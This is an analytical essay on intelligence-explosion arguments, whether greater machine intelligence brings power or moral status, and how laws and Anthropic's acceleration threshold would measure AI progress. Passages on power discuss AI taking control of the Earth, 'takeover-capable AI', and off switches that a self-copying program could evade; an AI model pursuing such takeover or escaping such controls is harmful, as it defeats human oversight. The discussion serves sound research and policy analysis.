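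Good's argument has the same form as the parodies, so its form can't make it persuasive. A defender needs evidence that designing AI differs from teaching. Programming ability is at least a better candidate than betterness, because it is a particular skill engineers use to build AI.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks what return a mind gets when it uses its improvements to improve itself further. The process resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, one initial improvement produces a total of 10, including the first, and the process dies out. At 1 or above, the process has no built-in end. A small difference in the return can therefore separate a modest gain from an explosion, and we can't infer the return from the fact that each version is more intelligent than the last.

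### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), is willing to grant that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach our level. He objects to the growth the argument then assumes. Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in their design abilities led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so the example doesn't link design ability to intelligence.

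Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Machines would face the same shortage, because it comes from the problem and not from the researcher.
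- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If we could do nine-tenths of a job instantly but not speed up the rest, the job would go ten times faster and no more.
- Hardware runs into physical limits. Some transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains at chess, Go and weather prediction.

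The last reason depends on the choice of scale. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. A program that gains the same number of points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the correct one, so chess can't show whether intelligence grows slowly or fast.

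Thorstad also asked his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has risen exponentially. METR's time horizon has since risen exponentially, although the same progress looks linear on another scale.

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Tom Davidson and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reply to critics such as Thorstad. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Ord makes a similar point with the example of AI that only makes research ten times faster. Growth would follow the same curve, but each year would bring a decade's progress.

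### Models that do without a scale of intelligence

Ord shows that some questions, such as whether there is a singularity in the mathematical sense, don't depend on whether we use a measure or its logarithm. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The answer can change on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. As a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity, its accuracy only reaches 100%. METR's time horizon could go to infinity in the same way. This would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

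He also argues that a true singularity depends mainly on how long each generation takes. If the first doubling takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. If no generation can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and a singularity is impossible however large each gain is. The growth could still be alarming, since twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096.

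Other recent models replace intelligence with quantities that are easier to measure. Many economic models of AI research add up researchers as if they were interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any great researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and uses two quantities instead:

- Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
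- Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do cannot substitute for each other. If AI becomes more efficient but people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks limit the overall pace. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same computers have to be divided among more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each quantity, which is the number of times that quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

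His best estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Explosions happen in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

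This model also offers an answer to Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. In the simplest case, if people have to do a tenth of the work, AI can make research at most ten times faster, but if their share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. How much bottlenecks matter therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one of their simulations, AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years.

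Tadepalli leaves out another possible bottleneck, the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on whether extra research labour can substitute for computing power. If it can, better software alone could set off an explosion. If labour is a poor substitute, better software alone could do so only under conditions so favourable that a constant number of human researchers could also set one off.

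### Do past gains count for or against an explosion?

Hanson argued in a response to Chalmers that intelligence is already growing without AI, through rising IQ scores and cultural development, and that these alone would eventually lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that they are too slow. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but not AI++. Even that projection is generous, since scores have stopped rising or have fallen in several countries. The gains also didn't lead to further gains in the way Good's argument requires. Extra years of school raise test scores, but nobody has shown that people with higher scores go on to raise their children's scores by even more.

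Firms come closer to a feedback loop, because they can reorganise themselves and use their profits to improve further. Yet they tend to improve slowly and lose some of what they learn. This is evidence against the idea that anything able to improve itself will do so faster and faster. It is weaker evidence about AI, because software can be copied in a way that a firm's best engineer can't.

The best historical precedent for an explosion is the growth of whole societies. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years population grew faster as it became larger, probably because more people had more ideas and those ideas made it possible to support more people. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. This growth was in the number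 of people and the stock of technology. The closest equivalent for AI is running more copies of a system, which doesn't require each copy to be more intelligent.

That precedent also shows that a feedback loop can speed up for a very long time and then stop speeding up within a generation. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which population growth kept accelerating until the number of people became infinite in 2026. The model fit much of the past, but growth slowed in the following decades, and there are now a little over eight billion people.

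Yudkowsky finds some support for his view in human evolution, in which brains kept growing without obvious signs of sharply diminishing returns. But natural selection produced those brains, and it didn't get better at improving them as they grew. Human evolution is therefore some evidence about how hard it is to improve a brain, but almost none about whether better brains are proportionately better at designing their successors.

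Of the five kinds of example, only AI programs now do a growing share of the work of designing their successors, so their record is the most relevant. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. We would expect this early in an explosion, but also if AI had sped up the easier parts of research once and the harder parts were about to become the bottleneck. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration. Ord's mathematics supports the warning, because returns over any limited period don't determine what happens later.

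Better data would narrow the range of possibilities. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long each generation of models takes to develop, and Tadepalli wants better measurements of efficiency in the leading models. Both quantities have ordinary units, so companies could report them before anyone agrees on how to measure intelligence.

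## What does "more intelligent" tell us about power, moral status and rules?

People fear an intelligence explosion mainly because they expect much more intelligent machines to be much more powerful. But a machine could be far above us on some scale of intelligence without being able to do much to us.

### An elephant and a mouse

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to us roughly as we relate to mice. Davis asks whether it might instead relate to us as an elephant does to a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs roughly 10,000 times as much as a mouse's, and most people would call the elephant more intelligent, but elephants don't control what mice do. Davis adds that human evolution is poor evidence that power grows with intelligence. A comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power, but the much larger earlier increase had no such effect.

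In the reply published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Rob Bensinger says Bostrom never claimed that more intelligence always brings a matching gain in power. He adds that the claim would be trivial if "intelligence" just meant a particular kind of power. Bensinger is willing to use the word in roughly that way, for power that doesn't depend on physical strength or on one particular environment. But then we have to find out what a machine can do before we can call it more intelligent than us, so we can't infer that it is powerful from its being more intelligent.

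His main answer to the elephant example is speed. Bostrom estimates that a machine could physically run at least a million times faster than a brain, partly because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals. Elephants and mice have no such difference in speed. Bensinger compares this advantage to that of someone sent a thousand years into the past with all the knowledge and technology of the 21st century, and thinks that person could plausibly become dominant.

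This argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because speed already has a ratio scale. But the comparison with a time traveller overstates the AI's advantage. The traveller arrives with technology that other people have already built and tested, while AI scientists running at that speed would only have done the thinking. If they wanted to know whether a drug prevents a disease for five years, they would have to wait five years, which would feel to them like five million years. Bensinger accepts that such obstacles could slow an AI down and make it easier to monitor.

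Power also depends on where a mind is and what it controls. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a language model on a server in the desert with no source of electricity. It can achieve nothing there, however well it would do in a data centre. Davis wants to use this dependence deliberately, by leaving power grids and nuclear weapons under the control of conventional software and putting an off switch inside every robot where the robot can't reach it. He thinks the switch would be easy to build because we build the robots. It would be harder to build for a program that can copy itself to other computers.

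#### An IQ of 6,455

Bostrom remarked that we could not infer what an AI could do from an IQ of 6,455, and we could not infer its power either. He wrote that we could not even be sure the AI was as generally intelligent as a normal adult, because it might have a bundle of special-purpose methods that solve IQ test questions superbly and do little else.

The number is also strange because an IQ only expresses someone's place in a population. If scores followed the usual bell curve all the way up, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. A score of 6,455 is 424 standard deviations above the average, and no population is large enough to include anyone with a score near that.

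Bostrom assessed what an AI could do using a list of "cognitive superpowers", which include strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research. This defines intelligence by domain, with the domains chosen for their bearing on power. A machine far ahead of us in these domains could be dangerous even if it were worse than us at many other things, such as painting and poetry. Bensinger notes that a self-improving AI would have more reason to learn electrical engineering than impressionist painting, so its strengths might well lie in the areas that matter most to us.

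### Has superintelligence already arrived?

The comparative definition sets a low threshold, since it requires no particular margin or breadth. Some people think AI has already passed a threshold of roughly this kind. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that computers had superhuman speed and memory for decades, but people didn't call this intelligence because it was so narrow. Language models then added roughly human-level language, reasoning and pattern recognition. Smith says AI with this combination of abilities can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no person can do.

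Smith grants that AI is still worse than us at some things, but he replies much as Russell did to Kelly. Smith's rabbit can tell sounds apart much better than he can, and nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent. He even suspects that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch.

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, and treats such a system as still to come. Someone who uses the word this way could agree with Smith about every test result and still disagree about whether superintelligence exists. Smith's standard also differs slightly from the comparative definition. He excludes calculators because they lack breadth, but he accepts breadth at about the human level, with superhuman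 performance only in some areas. He then has to judge that this combination of abilities beats a human mind overall, and someone who gave more weight to judgement and taste than to speed could disagree.

Smith is more cautious about power than his title suggests. In the version of his essay that Asia Times reprinted, he bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it also had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, highly capable robots and an automated supply chain for producing more AI. Of these, only memory is clearly a mental ability. If Smith is right, AI is already superintelligent but lacks the power that made people worry about superintelligence.

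Some people who do worry about it have proposed a new term, "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI that could outthink humanity as a whole. They would let "superintelligence" lose some of its meaning, because companies and journalists will use it for impressive but uneven systems regardless of what others prefer. The new term is clumsier, so it is less likely to catch on and lose its meaning in the same way.

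One objection is that whether an AI can overwhelm us depends on our defences as well as its intelligence. Better computer security could stop an AI from taking over without making it any less intelligent. An AI that isn't smarter than humanity as a whole might also defeat us if we organised only a fraction of our strength against it. Critics of the new term have therefore suggested "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger directly without mentioning intelligence. But this term is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can safely run a full test of whether an AI could take over.

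### Would a more intelligent machine matter more?

We protect people much more strictly than we protect mice, seemingly in part because people are more intelligent. A machine more intelligent than us might then seem to deserve more protection than we do.

Whether intelligence gives an AI moral standing depends on why intelligence matters. Some philosophers think that the capacity to reason is morally important in itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if this is right, an AI could have moral standing even if its mind were very unlike ours. Others care about intelligence because it tends to accompany something else, such as sentience, the capacity to have experiences like pleasure and pain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this correlation might be absent in a "strange intelligence", one with strengths and weaknesses very different from ours. We are used to animals that both solve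 difficult problems and feel pain, but we can't assume that a machine that solves such problems also feels pain.

If moral status depends on sentience, then learning that a machine is more intelligent than us doesn't tell us whether we could harm it. A newborn baby can suffer even though it can solve almost no problems, and few people think it is wrong to switch off a chess program that can beat every grandmaster.

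#### A status above persons

If a machine were sentient and far more intelligent than any human, would it have a higher moral status than ours? Philosophers have debated a similar case, in which drugs or genetic changes give some people vastly better minds. In 2009 Allen Buchanan doubted that these people would have a higher moral status than everyone else. He defended the view that being a person depends on passing a threshold, which is the ability to reason about how to act and to answer to others for what one does. On this view, everyone who passes the threshold has the same basic status. We already treat each other this way. Einstein reasoned better than most people, but nobody thinks it would have been right for a surgeon to kill an ordinary patient to save him.

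Jeff McMahan, writing that same year, took the possibility of a higher moral status more seriously. If our greater mental capacities give us a higher status than mice, we need some reason to think that even greater capacities wouldn't raise a being's status further. A higher status would presumably bring stronger protection. Many people think it can be right to kill a mouse to save a person, and by the same reasoning it might be right to kill a person to save a being of higher status.

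To apply Buchanan's threshold, we need to be able to tell whether a being has the relevant capacities, but we don't need to rank the beings above the threshold. The argument for a higher status relies on the claim that a machine is as far above us as we are above mice. Like Chalmers's definition of AI++, that claim needs at least an interval scale. "More intelligent than humans" doesn't specify the size of the gap, and a machine slightly better than us at most things would hardly be a candidate for a higher status.

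The capacities also have to be relevant to being a person. Many philosophers connect being a person with being aware of oneself as lasting through time. GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but could not form new long-term memories. If having a lasting self matters and mathematical ability doesn't, a dog that recognises its owner after a year apart may be closer to being a person than GPT-5 was.

### What do rules have to measure?

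Philosophers can leave a threshold vague indefinitely, but a company that might break the law by crossing it needs to know where it is, preferably before training the model.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. They described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

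The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a month earlier, has a less demanding definition of "artificial superintelligence". The system must match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, work autonomously for long periods, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

SB 53, California's 2025 bill on the most advanced AI, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with no comparison to humans.

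Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a different kind of rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Rule | What it compares | Does it need an order? | Does it need a margin? | Does it need a list of domains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI with all humans | Yes, on each task | Yes, a significant one | Yes, essentially all cognitive tasks |
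| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | AI with humans | Yes, in each domain | No, matching humans is enough | Yes, covering most domains or tasks |
| SB 53 | Computing used with a fixed amount | Only of amounts of computing | No | No |
| Amodei's wait | A new model with earlier ones | Yes | Yes, "much stronger" | Only if the law measures strength by domain |

None of these rules uses the comparative definition as it stands. A court enforcing a ban on AI "more intelligent than humans" would have to decide whether Smith is right that such AI already exists.

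Adding conditions creates a different risk, that the ban may never apply. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI. If those advantages are broad enough, a company could argue that its system is exempt because it doesn't outperform humans on essentially all tasks, even if it is far ahead at hacking and strategy. The senators' "most domains" is easier to satisfy but depends on how the domains are divided. Excelling at software could count as one domain towards a majority, or as three if writing, testing and repairing software count separately.

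Computing is easier to regulate because it is a true scalar. Regulators can compare any two training runs, one run can be exactly twice as large as another, and a company can calculate the total in advance. But computing is only a proxy for ability. If better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, the new model falls outside the definition.

Amodei's rule compares a model with its predecessors, so nobody has to rank it against people. But a law would have to define "much stronger". Suppose it meant at least 10 points higher on some index. A company could train models that scored 150, 156, 162 and 168, and use each to help build the next. Each step would be only 6 points, so the company would never have to wait, even though the last model scored 18 points above the first. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one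 that went through a wait, or with the starting model if none had. The model that scored 162 would then trigger the rule. But lawmakers would still be assuming that 10 points are the same amount of progress everywhere on the index.

### What does "twice as fast" require?

Anthropic already has a rule that depends on such an assumption. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions for the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

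METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

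These figures concern well-specified tasks with clear answers. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) opens with the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, so someone has to decide how much weight to give tasks that are hard to score.

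#### Which models count?

Any estimated rate of progress also depends on which models are in the data. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its rate of progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, when its Mythos model appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. He says someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue for that view.

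Epoch AI points out that a company can seem to be progressing faster if it releases models more often. In its study of acceleration across the industry, it therefore also ran the analysis with estimated scores for the days between releases, and its main conclusions didn't change.

#### When 1.97 is less than 2

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a 1.97-fold acceleration on one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

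METR was right, because no index of AI ability is accurate enough to separate 1.97 from 2. Suppose a company's index rose by 100 points in an earlier year and by 197 in the latest. If points near the top of the index represented 2% more progress than points lower down, the latest gain would be worth about 201 of the earlier points, and the company would have crossed the threshold. Any claim about rates requires more than a ranking, and one this precise requires a very good interval scale.

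The baseline matters just as much. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the average were 10 points a year and the fastest sustained rate were 12, recent progress of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but about 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate.

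The second condition is about causes, which can't be established by any index of ability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

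#### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

METR and Anthropic differed somewhat on when the company crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought it already had.

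On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The rule allows this because it covers both expected and observed progress. This wording is useful because a company that waited for a precise measurement might take precautions too late, but it also means that Anthropic's announcement doesn't confirm that its models are improving twice as fast as before.

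Outsiders can't check the measurement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. Amodei's November proposals include placing evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see such evidence. They would still need to agree on an index, a baseline and a set of models before they could tell a company that it had doubled its pace.
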